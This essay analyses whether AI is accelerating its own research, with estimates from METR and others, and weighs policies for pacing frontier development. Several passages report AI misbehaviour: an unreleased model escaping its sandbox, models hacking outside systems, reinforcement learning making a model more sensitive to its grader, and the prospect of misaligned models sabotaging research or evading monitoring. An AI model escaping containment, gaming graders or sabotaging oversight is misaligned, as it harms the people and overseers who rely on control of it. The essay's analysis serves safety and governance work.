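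The same multiplier applies to steady growth. If staff and chips keep growing at a rate that would once have tripled efficiency every year, a product of 0.6 eventually makes the growth rate 2.5 times as high, so efficiency grows nearly sixteenfold a year. Progress speeds up until it reaches this new rate, then stays there. If the company stops adding staff and chips, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. When the product is below 1, the pace of progress therefore still depends on chip supply, but each new chip produces more progress.

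The multiplier grows very quickly as the product approaches 1. A product of 0.5 doubles the growth rate, 0.8 multiplies it by five, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. People living through the acceleration would find it hard to tell a product of 0.9 from one of 1.1 until they saw whether progress levelled off.

### METR's evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence of acceleration comes from inside Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

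METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this highly uncertain. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed evidence from the report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck strong enough to prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion.

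The public evidence is weaker. When METR included other developers' models, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the trend. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes that interpretation much harder to defend.

AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because developers learned to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The new training method would have sped up progress even if people had done all the research. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI's help probably influenced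 the acceleration in late 2025.

### How much of the acceleration needed more compute

If AI really has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the investigation, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double.

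Algorithmic progress in turn needs both labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally and compute stays on its old path, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour, because progress grows with the square root of labour. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up ideas faster, so she guesses that labour has now sped up about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

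A rise from the fourfold gain in the earlier survey to twelvefold would matter a great deal for Cunningham and colleagues' condition. It would equal 15% per point if it took place over about seven points of the index, or over three or four points if labour accounts for half of research effort. But both figures are employees' estimates of their own productivity, and nobody has shown that the two surveys used the same question.

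Cotra's calculation assumes that experimental compute didn't grow unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it probably did, because a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

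AI would have to increase labour more than sevenfold to triple software progress through labour alone. If experimental compute also triples, tripling labour is enough, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out Tadepalli's view that much of the recent acceleration depended on extra chips. A company can put more chips into experiments without enlarging its final training runs, and METR did not verify how Anthropic divides its compute. If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration would weaken without extra chips, and would be evidence that AI makes chips more valuable to research but only limited evidence that AI can speed up research without more of them.

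### Longer tasks and cheaper work

METR also measures AI's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year, compared with every four to seven months in METR's earlier measurements. It also finds that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

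A longer time horizon lets AI take over more of the work that only people could do before. But time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and choosing a research direction is not such a task. A long time horizon is also weak evidence about the supply of chips for experiments.

Tadepalli's paper connects this trend to the loop. In his model, AI has to improve in capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, meaning how much research it produces per chip. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold everything up. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. The slower of the two therefore decides whether progress accelerates by itself, and the return on each must be above 1:

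smaller of (efficiency return, capability return) > 1

Using METR's earlier time horizons, Tadepalli estimated the capability return at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency return at only 1.07 (range 0.45 to 2.52). Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of all simulations. The faster time horizons of November would raise the capability return, which was already high enough in most simulations, but would not change the efficiency return.

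This is more favourable to self-sustaining acceleration than a product of 0.6, but the model covers only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments. Including that shortage could only make self-sustaining acceleration less likely, so 49% is better read as the figure if there are enough chips for experiments.

### Small training runs

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, less than a fifth of what Grok 4 used in 2025. The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's post, some of these models advanced the frontier of capability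 and many used far less than 10²⁶. The disclosure does not cover all of the year's models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

At almost the same time, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. This undermines the simplest argument from compute, that better models need ever larger training runs. A one-gigawatt data centre like the one at New Carlisle could do 10²⁶ operations in about six days. If the leading companies need no more than that, a shortage of power or chips won't stop them from training a new model. Algorithmic progress also complicates any agreement that relies on counting compute.

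However, a developer may need thousands of failed experiments to find a recipe that lets the final training run use little compute. If final runs take 10% of a company's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations needed about 10²⁷ operations of research compute in total. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

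If researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale, making full-scale runs smaller means each test needs less compute. The one-gigawatt site could fit about 60 runs of 10²⁶ operations into a year, compared with 12 runs the size of Grok 4's. That would be enough if human researchers came up with 60 good ideas a year. But AI systems that produced 6,000 could test only 1% of them at full scale, and they would also need chips to run on.

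Compute for experiments could therefore become a tighter constraint as AI gets better at research. AI companies are still buying chips as fast as they can, which is some evidence of this, though they need many of those chips to serve customers.

### The case for doubt

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that self-improvement is unlikely to carry AI far beyond human intelligence. He objects that defenders of the hypothesis assume a growth rate that very few processes sustain, and that they need much better evidence than they have offered.

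One of Thorstad's main reasons is that ideas get harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled steadily for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He also argues that fast improvement in the inputs may produce only slow improvement in intelligence. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. And if one necessary part of a system stops improving, it eventually limits the whole system.

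Cunningham and colleagues' calculation already includes the first two of these effects. A return to research of 1 means that effort had to triple every year to keep efficiency growing at a constant rate, so ideas were getting harder to find. Capability also rose by a fixed number of points for each doubling of compute. But steady gains in points are enough to sustain the loop if each point makes research at least 15% more productive, because the productivity gains compound. Thorstad's argument gives good reason to expect a weaker loop than enthusiasts assume, but it can't be used to tell whether the real figure is above or below 15%.

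The 18-fold increase in chip researchers took more than 40 years because universities had to train them. AI labour can grow much faster, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in six months suggests. The worry is that if companies can add effort that quickly, progress would accelerate for a while even if ideas became much harder to find.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is better supported. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only the parts of training that use half of the compute, efficiency can at most double. Similarly, software that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can at most become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of training than with others, which would produce "growth spurts" that end when the parts it helps less use most of the compute.

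METR's report is evidence that such limits have not yet stopped the acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Thorstad could accept that, because he disputes that growth will continue until AI is far beyond human intelligence, and a year or two of fast progress falls well short of that. But a temporary spurt could still cause harm. If a year's worth of progress arrived in two months, alignment researchers and regulators would lose ten months of preparation, even if progress then slowed.

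The most useful missing number is how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside AI companies. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress can sustain itself, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Progress became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but was not allowed to publish them.

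## Can rules slow the development that matters?

Most AI laws apply when a company releases a model or somebody uses it. If AI research drives the takeoff, the important steps come earlier, inside a few companies and on models that outsiders may never see. To slow those steps, a rule has to limit what a company trains, how much compute it devotes to research, or which models its researchers may use.

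### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits they agreed to set up:

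1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes what they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from everyone else and makes sure the fixes happen.

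None of the layers limits how capable a model may become or how soon a company may train the next one, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still develop models at full speed. The accord also has no legal force, although the signatories left open the possibility of laws later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

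Two of the signatories have slowed some of their own training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in an essay that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable model in September, at a real competitive disadvantage to itself (covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”*, 2026). The dates suggest either two pauses or one that lasted several weeks.

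Anthropic acted on 30 November. It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a new model that advances the frontier for research meant to make later models more capable. Outside evaluators now work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees.

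No rule now in force visibly slows capability gains. The accord doesn't limit them, state laws mostly require disclosure, and the pauses were voluntary. A national AI policy framework that the White House (2026) proposed was still not law in July. Meanwhile, progress has sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models, which falls as they get better at predicting text, dropped by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has dropped by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. It might have fallen faster still without OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic's measures are too recent to have had much effect. But 2026 was the fastest year on record, which is hard to explain if a rule is already holding development back.

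### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei calls on Congress to go further with legislation that has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development.

Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, as they now do at Anthropic. The government could block training and internal deployment as well as commercial releases, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. This would clarify his earlier plan, which could be read as covering only public deployment.

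The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. To control the pace of frontier development more generally, Amodei would stop companies from training or deploying models past certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. He opposes letting a federal law override stricter state laws. He also thinks a company that complied with the rules should still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

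The first three elements could expose a danger without slowing development. Development would slow only if the government used its power to block, or if one of the other two elements set a tight enough limit. Whether a limit is tight enough depends on how it works and how easily a company could get round it.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period lets a company finish a model, test it and perhaps sell it, but keeps the model out of capabilities research for a fixed time. Researchers have to work with older models in the meantime.

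METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how far a waiting period sets them back. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a model that is 14 days older has a time horizon about 8% shorter. The gap is 32% to 43% for a wait of 60 to 90 days, and 82% for the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested in August. If the time horizon doubled every month, the gap for 14 days would be 27%. A waiting period therefore has the most effect in the fastest takeoffs, and people who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development give up little by accepting one.

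It also delays a misaligned model's first chance to sabotage research or pass its goals on to a successor. The public may get to use a model before the developer's own researchers do, which would reverse the usual order and give outsiders time to find problems.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as research. Auditors would need to review a model's activity and judge which parts help improve later models. Most people would want to exempt safety testing, but a company could then describe capabilities work as safety work. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might also divide one large improvement into several small ones. An older model trained on the new model's answers would gain some of its ability, so the rule would have to cover those answers as well as where the new model runs.

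### Caps on research compute

A cap on research compute limits how much of a company's computing power goes into making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose starting with regular disclosures that an independent auditor verifies. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19% and increases the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

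Cutting research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute would reduce research compute by a factor of 4.3. In Gan's model, where speed depends on the square root of compute, that would roughly halve the pace of research. But if the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, research compute would return to its original level after about 13 months, even with the share held at 15%. A lasting slowdown would need a cap that tightened as companies bought more chips.

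Compute is easier to measure than risk, but companies could still evade a cap. The AI Futures Project worries that a developer might pay another firm to generate training data with AI, or learn from records of its customers' activity. Either practice would turn compute that officially serves customers into research compute. The project would ban both and rely on auditors, whistleblowers and harsh penalties for enforcement.

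Safety research raises a similar problem, because much of it also makes models more useful. The August proposal would require companies to spend perhaps 25% of their compute on safety and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would then be giving its discoveries to competitors. But companies may keep their best models and methods out of research they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to the systems that matter. The proposal would therefore start the requirement at about 5% and let researchers ask auditors to keep some details secret.

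### Approval that depends on a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Under a rule that requires one, a company has to persuade independent auditors before it goes ahead, and halt development if they aren't convinced.

The great advantage of limiting risk directly is that companies can comply by means other than slowing down. A company could win approval by choosing a safer design, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing one that misbehaved, and it could move quickly when the evidence was good. In August the AI Futures Project thought a well-run system of this kind would be ideal. As an example, it suggested limiting each company to roughly a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month. Three companies each running that risk for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe, so even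 a limit that sounds strict could permit a very high total risk.

By late November the group was arguing against the approach for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Westover also points out that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might officially approve dangerous projects.

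A company could exploit this without lying, by submitting a long argument that few outsiders could check, emphasising the tests its model passed and challenging every refusal as arbitrary. Officials could also abuse the system by being strict with a company they disliked. A cap on compute makes that harder, since the same percentage applies to everyone. Lifland nevertheless supports giving the government power to block models, because he thinks contested judgements by officials are better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

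### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed limits that rest mainly on pretraining loss. To measure it, researchers give a model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each correct token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average. At 0.76 the figure is 47%, and at 0.69 it is 50%.

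These small differences have gone with large differences in ability. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored 0.99 in 2022, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.76 and an unreleased model has reached 0.73. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured, OpenAI would go from 0.73 to 0.70 in about ten weeks and to 0.68 in about four months. A limit in that range could therefore start to constrain OpenAI in early 2027. Pachocki gives one example of a milestone that would let developers cross the limit, which is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

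Loss has an important advantage over a limit on training compute. Anthropic's small training runs of 2026 show that a company can get far ahead through better algorithms without crossing a compute threshold, but those algorithms still lower the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR making this point in favour of the proposal.

Comparing companies takes some care because a model that splits text into more tokens has a lower loss per token for the same total loss. If two models each accumulate a loss of 100 over a passage, one that splits it into 100 tokens scores 1.0 and one that splits it into 125 scores 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, complained that a naive version of the rule would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied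 that adjusting for this wasn't hard, and they are probably right, since measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would solve most of the problem.

Kaplan raised three objections that are harder to answer. The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, with capabilities measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

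| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are equivalent to roughly a thirtyfold increase in compute, and the limit would not have detected any of that gain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. In Kaplan's words, loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

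His second objection is that a company could worsen its loss on purpose while giving up almost nothing. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they might have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective or data for reasons that sounded legitimate.

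The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). The o3 experiment, in which more reinforcement learning made the model more sensitive to its grader, supports the objection. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that companies could also spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly warned that gains from outside pretraining would make AI harder to regulate.

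Pachocki anticipated part of this when he listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness and proposed using other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research, which are closer to what people worry about. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on loss alone, because companies could agree on it soon and improve it later. But they warn that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

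### How much delay each measure buys

The AI Futures Project has used its forecasting model to estimate the effect of several measures. The model's first milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best humans at AI research and can automate all of it. The second is an AI that dominates top human experts and can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to first milestone | Delay to second milestone |
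|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The group expects Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay to make dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later.

These figures are all medians from wide distributions. Those for the 60- to 90-day period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic has adopted its 14-day period only as an experiment, and only for models that advance the frontier. Lifland also thinks the estimated effect of the pretraining delay is slightly too low, but even tripling it would give nine days at most.

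A six-week delay to pretraining could postpone danger by only three days because the rest of the development process continues. Researchers still run experiments, find better algorithms and improve existing models through reinforcement learning, and they can use the chips that pretraining would have occupied. When the big run starts, it uses better training methods and probably more chips.

Suppose the run would have taken 90 days if it had started in November. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, six weeks of progress lets the company reach the same capability with 12% less compute, which shortens the run to 79 days. If the company's stock of chips also grows fourfold a year, the run takes 68 days, and the model arrives 20 days late instead of 42. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the model arrives only 11 days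 late. Researchers have other models, so the delay affects the next round of research only to the extent that they needed this one.

A waiting period works differently because it interrupts the loop between better models and faster research. Each new model has to wait before it can help build the next, so the delays add up over several generations. This is probably why the second milestone moves by nearly twice as much as the first. A cap on research compute slows the same loop continuously, which helps explain why Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap to gain about a year.

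Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that it is substantial for Anthropic. A company can lose a good part of its lead by starting one model late, while the industry reaches dangerous capabilities at almost the same time. The delay can still be worthwhile for the reasons Anthropic gave, since six weeks of security work could prevent a theft that would have undone any later attempt to slow down.

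Most of these measures share a weakness, which researchers call an overhang. If companies can't train a stronger model but keep finding better algorithms, they build up unused progress. If the limit ends or a company breaks it, capabilities could jump back towards the original trend. Somebody could also steal the algorithms in the meantime. A cap on research compute reduces this build-up, but it leaves a stock of chips that companies could switch back to research. Larsen and colleagues think a temporary delay is usually still worth having, unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good. For a smooth takeoff, how a limit ends matters almost as much as whether it exists, because lifting a cap in small steps would avoid the jump that an abrupt end might cause.

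### Too early, or good for the leaders?

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that the problem with pacing is that "no one knows what that means". Its supporters have different mechanisms in mind, many of them flawed, and a legislature that acted now could pick a bad one. For example, if Congress had written Pachocki's proposed limit on loss into law in November, companies would have had a reason to move into reinforcement learning, and the law might have taken years to correct. Leicht concludes that people should work out the details now, because he expects governments to attempt pacing soon whether or not anyone has a good plan.

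Another worry is that rules would protect the companies already in front. Audits, evaluators and safety cases have fixed costs. If these came to $50 million a year, they would be little more than 0.1% of Anthropic's compute spending at its recent rate, but 10% of a smaller company's $500 million budget. A rule could exempt smaller developers, as long as they stayed well behind the frontier. A percentage cap on research compute would be harder on ambitious challengers, because a company with four times as many chips as its rival would keep a fourfold advantage in research. A ceiling on capabilities would have the opposite effect, because the leader would have to stop and everyone else could catch up. The objection is a good reason to prefer some rules to others, and to be suspicious when a leading company recommends one that preserves its lead, but it is a less convincing reason to have no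 rules.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that slowing down could end progress altogether. On this view, investment drives AI forward in the short run, and it depends on momentum. If a pause frightened investors away, the money might not come back for a long time, and humanity could lose benefits worth accepting a moderate existential risk to get. This is a serious objection to halting the industry, especially now that the largest companies are close to needing outside money for their data centres. It has less force against a cap on research compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company more than doubles the compute it uses to serve paying customers. Investors who had bet on ever better models might still leave, but the company would have more revenue with which to reassure them.

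### Is self-policing enough?

Companies can act much faster than legislatures, and they know more about their own systems than any official does. OpenAI stopped training within weeks of a serious incident, while the EU will have taken seven years to apply its AI Act in full. An AI company also has strong reasons to avoid a disaster, since it could lose customers, staff and stock market value. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing of the accord that "safety is how trust is earned." Amodei believes that good practice can spread through competition. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible policy to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually become more interested in the policy.

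Some of the evidence against relying on this comes from the companies themselves. Altman and Brockman complained that they increasingly have to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers are following the same standards. Because it paused in September, OpenAI lost ground to rivals that carried on. They want common standards so that careful companies don't suffer for it, although their essay proposed no way to enforce them and no role for the government. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Mowshowitz adds that a company that stays ahead to set a good example also gives its rivals a reason to go faster.

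Self-policing can probably deal with dangers that hurt the company responsible, such as a product that leaks its customers' data. It works much less well when one company would have to bear the burden of preventing a danger to everyone. Voluntary agreements are also hard to reach. Altman has taken OpenAI employees through three proposals the industry has discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

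### Why some people want a pause

People who want a full pause think these measures are too small. If making superintelligence safe takes many years, a waiting period that gains five months or a compute cap that gains twelve would leave most of the work undone. Larsen and Dean themselves say that a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable. Lifland would use a pause to negotiate an international slowdown. Davidmanheim would stop all training until developers had agreed on rules, arguing that the risk is high and nobody yet knows which rules would work.

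A pause may also be easier to enforce than the subtler measures. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers or leave it idle. Auditors would not need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research or judge whether a model was safe. Some progress would continue, because people could still learn to run existing models more efficiently, and a company might prepare training data in advance. But the company could not train a new frontier model without openly breaking the rule.

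A blanket pause also stops useful work. Under the strictest version, safety researchers would lose their compute along with everyone else, and in Gan's model a pause gains much more when idle compute goes into safety. The AI Futures Project therefore treats a blanket pause as a stopgap until something better is ready. Amodei rejects a pause, but an agency with the power to extend his waiting period substantially and to block internal training could impose something close to one if it decided the danger was great enough.

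Congress might take up such a law in 2027, after Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh 2026, *AI*). That would be too late for the January start the AI Futures Project assumed. Until a law passes, a waiting period or compute cap can begin only if companies adopt it themselves.

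## How tightening one constraint changes the others

Slowing AI companies for a year also changes what they can do afterwards, because new chips keep arriving in the meantime. A chip shortage slows alignment research as well as the work that makes models more capable. A country that holds back its own companies gives foreign rivals a chance to catch up. Judging a pause, a chip shortage or a treaty requires accounting for these side effects.

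### After a pause ends

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so a company that pauses for 12 months ends up with four times as many chips and can do research twice as fast as when the pause began. The table below applies Gan's equations to pauses at the start of the takeoff, with safety research at its usual 5% of compute. The last two columns compare the risk of catastrophe if compute stays constant during the pause with the risk if it keeps growing and the company restarts at full speed.

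| Length of pause | Takeoff after restart (months) | Second half of the capability range (months) | Delay to the end (months) | Risk, compute frozen | Risk, compute growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 2.9 | – | 75% | 75% |
| 12 months | 11.2 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 40% | 52% |
| 24 months | 6.5 | 1.4 | 12.5 | 18% | 28% |

The accumulated chips are an overhang that makes the later rise steeper. A year's pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months, and the most dangerous stretch passes more quickly. The pause still lowers the risk, but the overhang cancels about a third of the benefit. Growing compute weakens milder restraint in the same way. Gan finds that when a company halves the share of compute it gives to capabilities research, the takeoff lasts 22.1 months instead of 18.

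A rule limiting research compute at the restart can prevent most of this. If the company moves its idle research compute into safety during a 12-month pause, the risk falls to 20% when it restarts with all its new chips. Gan finds that the risk falls to 15% if the company instead restarts with only the research compute it would have had without the pause and uses the rest to serve customers.

The model may understate the danger of an overhang. It treats a sudden gain in capability as no more dangerous than the same gain spread over a year, except that researchers have less time to learn. Carlsmith also worries about harm to a society that has not adapted to the progress built up during a pause. On the other hand, the model assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate while they can't use them to train better models, and they would probably buy fewer. But data centres take one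 to three years to build, so much of what companies had already ordered would still arrive during a short pause.

### The case for starting early

People once used the overhang argument to support building AGI sooner. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning behind OpenAI's early strategy, without fully accepting it. It quotes Sam Altman, who wrote that many people thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly, partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang". If developers always use the chips that exist, no unused stock builds up to power a sudden jump.

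The post adds two other reasons. The leading developers were few, Western and fairly worried about safety, so they might coordinate more easily than a larger, more varied group would later. A month during takeoff is also more useful than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments can respond to dangers they can see. A leading company might therefore be right to use up any overhang, even if that made AGI arrive sooner.

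One commenter replied that companies can't choose a slow takeoff because the technology mostly determines its speed. They have more control over when it starts, so hurrying might bring a takeoff that is both early and fast. Another guessed that a pause adds six months now but removes three later on. On that estimate, pausing is worthwhile unless the later months are more than twice as valuable. A third commenter thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time now, which would make the pause not worthwhile.

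That trade made more sense in 2023, when alignment researchers could learn much less from AI models than they can today. A pause now would gain some of the valuable time that the early strategy was meant to save.

### When scarce chips help safety

A general shortage of chips slows everything a company does. It helps safety only if capabilities research depends on chips more than safety research does. Suppose the speed of capabilities research is proportional to Cᵃ and the speed of safety research to Cᵇ, where C is the company's compute. If the company has half as much compute, the safety knowledge it gains for each step in capability changes by a factor of

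2ᵃ / 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁻ᵇ

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.25, the company gains about 19% more safety knowledge per step. If a and b are equal, it gains no extra knowledge and operates each dangerous model for longer, so the shortage makes matters slightly worse.

For now a is probably larger than b, since much alignment work needs little computing power. That could change as AI takes over the research. If alignment teams came to rely on thousands of AI systems to do this work, a chip shortage could hurt them as much as it hurt everyone else. Carlsmith points out that any system of restraint has to leave enough compute for AI to work on alignment.

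The effect of a chip shortage also depends on what the company cuts. In Gan's model, a company that lost 5% of its compute and took all of it from the share it usually gives to safety would keep improving its models at the same speed but learn about safety half as fast. Whether a shortage helps or harms could therefore depend on whether a rule protects safety's share.

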